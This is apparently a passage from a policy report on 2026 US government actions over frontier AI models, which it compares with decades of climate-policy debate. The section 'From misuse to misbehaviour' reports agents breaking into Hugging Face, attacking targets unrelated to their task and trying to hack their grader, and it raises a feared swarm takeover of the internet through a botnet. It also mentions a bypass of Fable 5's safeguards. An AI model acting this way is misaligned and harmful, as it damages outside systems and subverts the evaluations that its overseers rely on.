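| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both from all customers |
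| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request |
| 30 June | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to approved American organisations |

Officials were worried that people would use these models to hack, not that the models would pursue their own aims. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the size of misalignment risk. It is better evidence about whether intervention can work and what it costs, because officials who feared a rogue model would probably use the same powers.

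### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that its partners could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the alarm in Washington. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

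The White House was also informally deciding who could use Mythos. When Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to the model, officials blocked the expansion. Dean Ball called this an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to *Dean Ball on Claude Mythos*, a post on the blog of the software company MindStudio.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May in front of the chief executives of leading technology companies. He cancelled at the last minute because he and his advisers had doubts and some executives objected. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new AI model. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days. It otherwise mostly matched a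 draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the signed text published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to devise classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic espionage, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to let the government examine these models for up to 30 days, and could work with officials to choose which trusted partners got early access. Another clause bars reading this as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

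The 30 days run before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, not before it goes on sale. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' early access may last, or set a deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered. A developer that volunteered could therefore come under pressure to delay its release by much more than a month.

David Sacks defended the order, saying that the shorter review would let companies take part without delaying their releases and that the text expressly forbade a licensing regime. Ball thought it laid the groundwork for one, and asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams, who wrote the CSIS analysis, instead called the order timid, since most large developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their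 models before release. They doubted it would change much.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Within ten days, the government's existing powers mattered more than the order's careful wording. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next day that Anthropic would disable both models for all customers. The company presumably could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, some of whom would have been living in the United States.

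ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software flaws and potentially exploit them.

This was a good reason to act fast. Officials could not know how many other people had found the same method, and anyone with an account might have used it. A bank or hospital cannot undo a break-in. Taking the model offline for a few weeks would give Anthropic time to repair the safeguards and others time to repair vulnerable software.

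The restriction officials chose is harder to defend. A ban on foreign nationals doesn't stop an American criminal from using the model. If officials wanted to keep the model available to Americans, they failed, and if they wanted it offline altogether, export controls were a roundabout way to do it.

OpenAI complied with the government's request about GPT-5.6 Sol without being ordered to. Its main rival, Anthropic, had just lost two products overnight, so OpenAI had little reason to test whether the request was really optional. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought politics was involved. In remarks the institute republished, he said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic". He worried that companies out of favour would have to pull models off the world market "late on a Friday afternoon", as Anthropic had.

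The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against the idea that the administration was pursuing only Anthropic. But they held back a model that was not yet on sale, while Anthropic's customers lost one they were already using. The public record does not show whether officials had learned from the first case to step in earlier or were treating OpenAI more gently.

### Pre-approval without criteria

On 26 June, the day OpenAI announced its limits, Ball published *What Should Be Done* in Hyperdimensional. He argued that the United States now had pre-approval in practice and that nobody knew what a company had to do to pass. As far as he could tell, even officials had no standard, so they would refuse every request to release a model as capable as Mythos until they had one.

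Ball blamed a lack of expertise. The administration had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, then fired him within days. CAISI's other staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis. Ball thought even a standard published the next day might be out of date by September.

Ball also thought the delays were expensive. Developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, the 18 days without Fable 5 used up about 15% of it. He worried more about data centres, which companies were building on the assumption that they could sell AI worldwide. If the government let only a hundred or so companies buy the best models, investors might panic, and the damage could spread to the energy and battery firms that expected to supply those data centres.

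Ball was too pessimistic about how officials would behave. Anthropic restored Fable 5 four days after he wrote, so officials could evidently approve it before the review framework was finished. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) dates the White House's meetings with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the final version to 3 and 4 August. But Ball's main complaint still holds, because no developer could have worked out in advance what would satisfy officials.

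Ball's alternative built on his work with Fathom on private supervisors licensed by the government. They would audit developers instead of approving models. Congress would turn the state transparency laws into federal law, and the auditors would check whether each company followed its own safety plan and how it supervised AI systems that do AI research. One auditor might specialise in hacking, another in biological weapons and another in recursive self-improvement. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could encourage it by buying only from certified companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), an earlier version of the plan, made certification optional and would have protected certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

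Ball prefers private auditors partly because foreign governments might trust them more than an American agency, which could spare companies some duplicate checks abroad. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht doubts that the auditors would stay independent of the government. They would see valuable secrets, so officials would probably make them meet expensive security standards. The government could then in effect choose the auditors by deciding who met those standards. Ball concedes that auditors would at first only check companies against plans the companies had written. But he argues that developers currently know the most about what a good plan looks like, and that auditors working inside these companies would learn quickly.

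Ball's plan also includes little about emergencies. An audit might have caught the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards before release, but it would not have settled what officials could do once Amazon reported the weakness in a model already on sale. A law would have to specify who can order a withdrawal, on what evidence and for how long.

In October, Anthropic's leaked draft bill addressed part of this. It would have let the government act against an advanced model only when the model posed an imminent and catastrophic risk, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). Critics said this would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. The threshold may have been too high, but the law in June had none written for AI.

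### Was the government too clumsy or just unprepared?

Opponents of regulation can fairly say that June went much as they had predicted. Officials published no criteria, kept their threshold secret and sidelined the staff best able to advise them. A restriction they meant for foreigners affected every customer. They moved from a voluntary scheme to compulsion in ten days. If this is how the government handles two or three models, a permanent licensing agency could treat every model the same way.

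Supporters of intervention can reply that officials improvised because opponents had left them no better option. About seven months before Ball's essay, a leaked draft order called the danger of AI catastrophe a "purely speculative suspicion". Ball wrote that the people behind this view had seen modest state transparency laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophes those laws were meant to prevent. He called their advice deeply mistaken and regretted not countering it more forcefully while he worked in the White House. A reader who described long experience in government agreed, in a comment on Hyperdimensional's *What if the hardest disagreements around frontier AI are not technical*. The reader argued that the lack of an authorised body had left a Commerce official working late to find a "rather twisted" justification in the export rules.

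Lack of preparation explains the government's choice of a ban on foreign nationals better than clumsiness does. If a law had let officials order a developer to repair a specific safeguard within a week, and suspend the model only if the developer failed, they would have had a much narrower option. But the lack of a law does not explain what happened at CAISI. The government already had a team of testers and agreements with most of the big developers, and it chose to make little use of them. Even if Congress gives an agency money and duties, a president can still ignore its experts.

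It would also be unfair to blame everyone who opposed a safety bill. SB 1047 was a state bill and would not have set rules for how federal officials responded to a weakness in Fable 5. California's SB 53 was already in force, and it leaves release decisions to the company. The missing law was federal, and the people who spent 2025 trying to block state rules without putting anything in their place bear more responsibility for its absence.

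Both accounts are arguments against pre-approval at an official's discretion, but weak arguments against transparency laws, which give officials little discretion to misuse.

Records from June would be the best evidence of which account is closer to the truth. If officials looked for a narrower power and their lawyers could not find one, a better law would probably have helped. If they had narrower options and ignored them, they might have ignored a new law too. Later reviews will also be evidence, because officials have had a finished framework since August and no longer have to improvise. If they still take unpredictable amounts of time, or treat similar models differently, a lack of rules was not the main problem. Outsiders will find this hard to check while the threshold is classified, but developers know how long each review took and could publish the figures.

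### From misuse to misbehaviour

By September, the worry in Washington had grown to include models misbehaving as well as people misusing them. That month Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing development. One was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. As Amodei describes it, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them.

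He feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Although this was a worry rather than a calculation, it was directly about misalignment, and it came from someone who could see how quickly his own company's models were improving.

Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models if they had the time. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first get the same kind of access as employees, a step Anthropic adopted at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, with government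 help where the law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

Ball partly agreed with them. He signed an open letter on pacing that called for government support for an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he explained that the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would leave progress "still much faster than even today's rate". He wanted to limit a future acceleration rather than slow current progress. Even so, few people who object to licensing as strongly as he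 does would have signed.

### The White House Accord

Trump responded with a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. He called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the Accord asks companies for four layers of checks, some by an independent board and some by outside evaluators. It also vaguely mentions possible future laws or regulations. Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Amodei called the Accord "a start".

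The Accord is close to the ideal policy for someone who accepts the risk and opposes new laws. It requires no licences, creates no new agency for industry to capture, and lets companies change their methods as the technology changes. It also goes beyond the laws of California and New York by calling for outside evaluators.

But a company faces no fine for breaking a moral promise. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some people at OpenAI had already seen the trouble coming, so more internal oversight would help only if the company's leaders had to act on such warnings. Independent directors and evaluators could make that more likely, especially if they could report their findings to someone outside the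 company.

### Would a 14-day wait make a difference?

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed putting much of this into law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the essay's five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the frontier in general. Anthropic began with its own 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. The wait restricts only the model's use in research on later models, not its release to customers.

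The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his own view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the level of ability that worries him. The table shows the maximum delay that waits of different lengths could add over those six generations.

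| Wait after each model | Longest total delay over six models |
|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | 12 weeks |
| 60 days, the lower figure proposed for law | About 12 months |
| 90 days, the higher figure proposed for law | About 18 months |

The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His legal proposal might barely add a year, and Anthropic's voluntary wait cannot add nearly that much. However, Amodei describes the voluntary wait as a small first step, and a company that waited three months while its rivals did not could soon lose its lead.

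Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with several of the essay's proposals but does not share its optimism. Amodei argues that Anthropic's safety standard leads other companies to raise their own. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's standard is "still woefully inadequate" and that competing to reach it also speeds up the race to superintelligence.

The right was no more receptive. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks's objection that a slowdown agreed between companies would be a cartel applies less well to a waiting period set by Congress. His objection about China still applies, because Chinese developers would not have to wait. Amodei replies that America can use export controls to keep its lead while it takes reasonable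 precautions.

Critics who suspect Anthropic of using regulation against its rivals now have to explain why it adopted the two-week wait by itself. They can answer that such a short wait does the company little harm. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the essay appeared, which suggests investors expected little harm. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and some investors may have been buying for other reasons.

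### What might the new Congress do?

Amodei's proposals now depend on a Congress that Democrats will control from January 2027, after winning both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But candidates backed by the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, and it judged that strong legislation had become much more likely. Trump could still veto such legislation, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

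Preemption will probably be the hardest part to negotiate, and Anthropic has moved away from the opponents of state laws. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted that Congress could override state safety rules if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. By November, Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of liability, so a company that obeyed the new law could still face lawsuits. His position rules out the protection Ball had offered certified developers in 2025. A bill that combined Ball's audits with Amodei's floor would lose much of what might attract companies that want one national set of rules.

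In a November statement for the Cato Institute, Juan Londono advised the new Congress to regulate lightly and concentrate on "core concerns". After June, the government itself could reasonably be one of them. Londono already worries about officials' power to punish AI companies, which only legislation or the courts can limit. A short law could require officials to publish their criteria, give reasons for any restriction and lift it after a fixed number of days unless a judge extends it.

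Ball compares AI companies to cryptocurrency companies, which had a hard time with regulators in the early 2020s. He says even most of the hardline libertarians in crypto came to prefer clear rules to what they were going through. AI companies may be reaching the same conclusion, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all expressed some support for independent auditors by the end of June.

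## How did the same split play out in climate policy?

On 25 July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against the kind of climate treaty that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. The Byrd–Hagel resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound rich countries to limit their emissions unless developing countries accepted limits over the same period. It did not deny that greenhouse gases were warming the planet, and John Kerry, who wanted strong action on climate, voted for it. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol the following year but never asked the Senate to approve it.

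The condition about developing countries is a tractability argument, because factories could move to China or India and emit there instead, while the condition about the economy is a cost argument. David Sacks makes both arguments about AI when he warns that an approval agency would slow America down while China carried on.

Attacks on the science continued alongside these arguments. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) classified three decades of speeches in Congress in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* and found a spike in attacks on climate science in 1997, the year of the resolution. Arguments against the remedies became much more common later. By 2009, when the House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, about 15% of speeches that mentioned climate change contained a contrarian claim. Across all the speeches, about a third of contrarian claims were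 that climate policy raises costs.

Party and ideology predicted these claims far better than money or local jobs did. In the researchers' model, a Republican's speech had a 9.5% chance of containing one, compared with 0.77% for a Democrat's. Among Democrats, those from West Virginia, a coal state, argued against climate solutions most often.

### The lukewarmers

Some people, who called themselves lukewarmers, accepted the physics but expected less warming than most climate scientists did. Two of the best known were Matt Ridley, a British writer, and Patrick Michaels, who ran a science centre at the Cato Institute until Cato closed it in 2019.

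The lukewarmers' case depended mostly on climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Lukewarmers thought the true value was near the bottom. They had some support in the scientific journals, where Nic Lewis and Judith Curry published estimates of about 1.5 to 1.7°C in 2018. Scientists could test this size argument by continuing to improve their estimates of climate sensitivity.

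### Lomborg's priorities

Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, made the best-known cost argument. His book *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001) argued that most environmental trends were better than campaigners claimed. *Situating Bjørn Lomborg in the History of Climate Politics* (Olsen and Andersen, 2025) describes how scientists accused him of misusing data and how a Danish scientific body ruled against the book. The Danish science ministry later overturned that ruling because of flaws in how the body reached it.

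Unlike the free-market economist Julian Simon, who inspired the book, Lomborg wanted governments to act on climate change. He set up the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which economists rank ways to improve the world according to how much good each dollar does. In 2004 its panel considered how to spend an extra $50 billion. It put controlling HIV and AIDS first and all three climate proposals last.

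One of those proposals was a steep carbon tax designed by the economist William Cline. According to an extract in Grist, it would have cut emissions by about 40% at the start and by 63% at its peak in 2200. Cline gave the welfare of future generations the same weight as that of people alive today, which many economists reject. The low ranking therefore applied to an ambitious tax and a disputed way of valuing the future, and is little evidence of how a modest tax would have ranked.

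Lomborg recounts in *Global Problems, Smart Solutions* that in 2009 the project assembled a panel of five economists to compare responses to climate change alone. They favoured research into clean energy and into cooling the planet by brightening clouds, and again ranked high carbon taxes last. Lomborg himself was less hostile to carbon taxes and endorsed one, according to *Calculating Climate Costs*, The Bulwark's review of his 2020 book.

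Lomborg (2020), in *Welfare in the 21st century*, used one of the UN panel's scenarios to argue that human welfare would probably rise to 450% of its present level by 2100 without climate damage and to 434% with it, a loss of about 3.6%. At the growth rate these figures imply, climate damage would delay reaching the 450% level by about two years.

The estimate is an average, so it is a poor guide to how climate change would affect a farmer in Bangladesh, and it describes the expected outcome, not the worst one. In *The Costs of Inaction*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Lomborg (2014) said that even the smartest climate policy would cost almost as much this century as doing nothing. That comparison leaves out much of the benefit of cutting emissions, because people pay for the cuts now, while much of the damage avoided would come after 2100.

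### Is setting priorities a form of delay?

Critics often accuse people like Lomborg of simply replacing one excuse with another. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues looked for such a change in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021). They collected 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs had published between 1998 and 2020. People labelled a sample of about 87,000 paragraphs, which the researchers used to train a program to sort the rest into five kinds of claim: warming is not happening, people are not causing it, it is not bad, the solutions will not work, and climate scientists or campaigners are unreliable.

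In the early years, the think tanks attacked solutions about as often as they attacked scientists and campaigners. After 2008 they attacked solutions more, through the end of the study. Claims that climate policy is harmful made up over 40% of their total in the second quarter of 2009, when the House was about to vote on its emissions cap. The blogs continued to attack the science and scientists most.

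The timing alone does not show bad faith, because people discuss a policy most when legislators are about to vote on it. The claims about clean energy look more like bad faith. The share of claims saying that it would not work peaked in the second quarter of 2020, after wind and solar power had been getting much cheaper for years. If the think tanks had been responding to the evidence, they should have made this claim less often.

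The researchers could also compare the claims with funding data for 14 think tanks. Those that relied more on ten major conservative donors devoted more of their effort to attacking science and scientists and less to attacking solutions. The sample is tiny and cannot show causation, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that everyone who opposed climate policy was working for the same funders as the people who denied the science.

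In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) identified 12 arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. They drew the list mainly from their own knowledge as social scientists, refined it using news articles and testimony to the Massachusetts legislature, and sorted the arguments into four groups. The last column below adds a similar argument about AI for each.

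| Group | Climate example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Other countries emit more than we do | China will not slow down |
| Push solutions that change little | New technology will cut emissions without restrictions | Customers will pay for aligned models |
| Emphasise the downsides | Climate policy will keep people poor | Regulation will delay new medicines |
| Surrender | Society cannot change that much | Nobody can enforce a ban |

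Lamb and colleagues place Lomborg in the third group for saying that abandoning fossil fuels as fast as possible would slow the growth that has lifted billions out of poverty. They acknowledge that these arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. Their list therefore helps readers recognise an argument but not judge whether it is wrong. For example, China might really refuse to slow down, whatever the motives of the person who says so.

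Lomborg answers that choosing between good causes is different from putting one off. In Fortune (2020) he called for spending on innovation, adaptation and research into cooling the planet, along with "smart carbon taxes". But he argued that "we can't do it all", because money is limited and health care and education need it too.

The principle is sound, and Lomborg supports measures that someone who only wanted delay would have little reason to propose. His weakest assumption is that money a government does not spend on climate will go to something better. Governments do not base their budgets for malaria nets on what the country saved by not taxing carbon, and a carbon tax raises money that could pay for the nets. Anyone who says that AI regulation diverts effort from more urgent problems should likewise be able to say who would redirect the effort, and to what.

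Paul Stern (2020) replied to Lamb and colleagues in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* that campaigners who want strong action can also delay useful measures by insisting on transforming society and dismissing smaller steps.

### How much is a loss in 100 years worth today?

Lomborg borrowed much of his economics from William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won a Nobel prize for models that combined the economy and the climate. Nordhaus's most important dispute was with the British economist Nicholas Stern, who concluded in a 2006 review for the British government that unchecked warming would do damage equivalent to losing at least 5% of world output every year, forever. Stern put the cost of avoiding the worst of it at about 1% of output a year. Nordhaus accepted the same climate science but wanted a carbon tax that started low and rose over decades.

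Much of the difference came from the discount rate. Economists usually build it from impatience (how much less a person's welfare counts because it comes later), the growth rate, and γ, the curvature of utility from Charles Jones's models:

discount rate = impatience + γ × growth

The last column applies each rate to $1 trillion of damage that happens in 100 years.

| | Impatience | γ | Growth | Discount rate | Value today |
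|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

Stern would pay up to 53 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage. He thought it wrong to count people's welfare for less because they are born later, and discounted it by 0.1% a year only because humanity might die out first. Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the returns that people earn and expect in markets. If investments return 5.5% a year, he reasoned, a government that accepts 1.4% on climate policy could leave future generations better off by investing elsewhere.

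Impatience explains only part of the gap. If Nordhaus adopted Stern's 0.1% rate for impatience, his discount rate would fall to 4.1% and the damage would be worth $18 billion today, still far below Stern's figure. The rest of the gap arises because Nordhaus expected people to become richer than Stern did, and assumed that the value of an extra dollar falls faster as they do. Evidence can partly settle the disagreement about growth, but how much weight a society gives to people not yet born is a value judgment.

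Economists have since moved closer to Stern, although no experiment proved him right. For a 2018 paper, Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting, and the median discount rate they gave was 2%. At that rate, the trillion dollars of damage is worth $138 billion today.

### Weitzman's extreme outcomes

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought Stern and Nordhaus both paid too little attention to the worst cases. In a 2009 paper, he argued that these cases could dominate the calculation if their probability shrinks more slowly than their damage grows.

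Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of a larger loss, a 0.01% chance of an even larger one, and so on. If each loss is five times as large as the one before, the expected losses are $10 billion, $5 billion and $2.5 billion, and the total never exceeds $20 billion, however long the list gets. But if each loss is 20 times as large, the expected losses are $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion, and they keep growing, so the least likely outcomes matter most. Statisticians call this kind of risk fat-tailed.

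Weitzman thought climate change might be like this because nobody could rule out a very high climate sensitivity. He roughly estimated a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C. He listed runaway computer systems among the few other dangers that might have the same property.

Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's result depended on a strange assumption about preferences. In Weitzman's mathematics, losing all consumption is infinitely bad, so society should give up almost everything to avoid even a minute chance of it. Societies do not make such sacrifices to avoid asteroid strikes. When Nordhaus tried extreme assumptions in his own model, he found that catastrophe occurred only if climate sensitivity was very high, damage rose very steeply with warming and governments did nothing as the danger became clear. Weitzman was less confident that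 governments could change course in time, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

Nordhaus was right that an infinite loss is a poor guide to policy, but Weitzman's argument does not depend on one. A 1% chance of ruin can justify a large expense by itself, for the reasons given in "When does a real risk justify a costly rule?"

### What the evidence settled about size

For more than 30 years, scientists hardly narrowed their estimated range for climate sensitivity. An American panel gave 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. In 2020, Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from the physics of processes such as cloud formation, temperature records since the nineteenth century, and traces of ancient climates. Their likely range was 2.6 to 3.9°C. The next year the IPCC adopted 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C and less than a 5% chance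 that the true figure was above 5°C.

This counted against both the lukewarmers and the highest estimates. Lewis disputed the result, and in 2022 he reworked the study's evidence with different methods and data and got a central estimate of about 2.2°C. That was still well above the 1.5 to 1.7°C he had published four years earlier.

Expected emissions also fell. Many studies had used a scenario called RCP8.5, which leads to more than 4°C of warming by 2100, to represent a world without climate policy. It assumed that coal use would grow about fivefold by the end of the century. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected warming of up to 2.8°C under the policies then in force.

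People who had called the worst scenario unrealistic, including Lomborg, were largely right. However, the outlook improved partly because governments had supported clean energy and it had become cheap. The lower forecast therefore reflects both earlier exaggeration of the danger and action to reduce it.

The financial damage is much less certain. Nordhaus's 2016 model put the loss from 3°C of warming at about 2% of world output, while some later studies found losses several times as large. One of the most widely reported, published in *Nature* in 2024, estimated that the world was already committed to losing 19% of its income within 26 years. The journal retracted it in December 2025, after critics showed that faulty data for Uzbekistan had distorted the result.

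The fall in disaster deaths also supports the opponents' case for adaptation. According to the World Meteorological Organization, weather-related disasters killed an average of more than 50,000 people a year in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 in the 2010s, although reported disasters became more frequent. Better warnings saved many lives. The fall shows that a forecast of harm can be badly wrong if it assumes that people will not adapt, though it does not show that warming is harmless. Dean Ball makes the same complaint about forecasts of AI disaster.

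### Which policies cut emissions?

Supporters of climate policy could eventually cite measures that had worked. In 2024, Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues pooled studies of 21 carbon-pricing schemes and found that at least 17 had reduced emissions. The reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or 4% to 15% after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

Most policies achieved much less. Also in 2024, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues compared sudden falls in emissions in 41 countries over about two decades with 1,500 policies. They linked only 63 large falls to policy, usually to a combination of measures. Britain, for example, combined a minimum carbon price for power stations with other rules that made coal less attractive. Their method could miss policies that worked slowly, so some of the other measures may have worked too. But the result supports people who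 say that passing a climate law is very different from cutting emissions.

Another finding helped opponents more directly. The Kyoto Protocol let rich countries meet their targets partly by paying for projects meant to cut emissions in poorer ones. A 2016 study for the European Commission concluded that 85% of the projects it covered were unlikely to have delivered the extra reductions they promised, often because the projects would have gone ahead without the payments.

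The other concerns the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's rule to cut power stations' carbon dioxide emissions to 32% below the 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court blocked the plan in 2016, and it never took effect. Power stations reached the target in 2019 anyway, mainly because cheap natural gas and renewables replaced coal. Anyone who had called the rule essential for meeting that target was wrong, though someone who wanted a stricter rule could fairly reply that the target had been too easy.

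### How much did it cost?

Pessimists about the price of clean energy were wrong by a wide margin. In a 2022 paper, Rupert Way and colleagues checked 2,905 projections of how quickly solar power would get cheaper between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. The table applies each rate to a starting cost of $100.

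| Yearly fall | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.6%, the average projection | $77 |
| 6%, more than any projection | $54 |
| 15%, the actual fall | $20 |

Both sides can claim some credit. Lomborg had long argued that the world would give up fossil fuels only when something cheaper came along, as solar power increasingly is. But he wanted governments to fund research and was sceptical of subsidies for installing the panels then available. Goksin Kavlak and colleagues estimated in 2018 that policies that expanded the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in solar module costs since 1980. The extra demand gave manufacturers a reason to build bigger factories and improve their methods. Germany's early subsidies helped make panels cheaper worldwide, though they were an expensive way to cut the country's own emissions.

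Regulators have also tended to overestimate the cost of rules. In 2000 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts with later costs for more than two dozen environmental and workplace safety rules. Forecasts of total cost were too high for about half the rules and too low for only a few.

Supporters of regulation often cite this finding but tend to leave out the reason for it. Total costs were below forecast largely because the rules removed less pollution than officials had expected. Forecasts of cost per unit, such as per tonne of pollution removed, were too low about as often as they were too high. If a rule costs half as much as forecast because it removes half as much pollution, the forecast of its benefits was too high as well. The study found that forecasts consistently overstated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives,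 such as tradable permits, which let companies look for the cheapest way to comply. Industry's high cost estimates for AI rules may well be wrong too, but this study is not enough to show it.

### The United States reopens the question

Agreement among researchers did not bring agreement among voters. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post that draws on work by the political scientist Deborah Guber, points out that half of the American public became more sceptical of human-caused warming as experts came to agree on it. Lomborg, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2024, predicted that voters would reject expensive climate measures or have them reversed.

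In the biggest reversal so far, on 12 February 2026 the Trump administration rescinded the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and repealed all federal greenhouse-gas standards for cars and trucks. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for limiting vehicle emissions, and the agency made similar findings for power stations and the oil and gas industry. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* claims that these changes will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion.

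The administration first tried to reopen the argument about the size of the risk. In its August 2025 proposal, it called the science too uncertain to support the finding, relying on a report by five outside scientists, including Judith Curry. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court later ruled that the group had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership.

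The EPA dropped the scientific argument from its final rule. According to JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA’s Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the agency did not rely on new findings about climate change. The official summary in the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) argues that the Clean Air Act does not let the agency regulate emissions on the basis of global warming. It adds that limits on vehicle emissions have no material effect on the dangers identified in 2009.

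That second claim is about tractability. JD Supra's *EPA Eliminates Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* reports the EPA's view that even ending all emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the global climate through 2100. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* objects that the agency has presented a scientific question as a reading of the statute.

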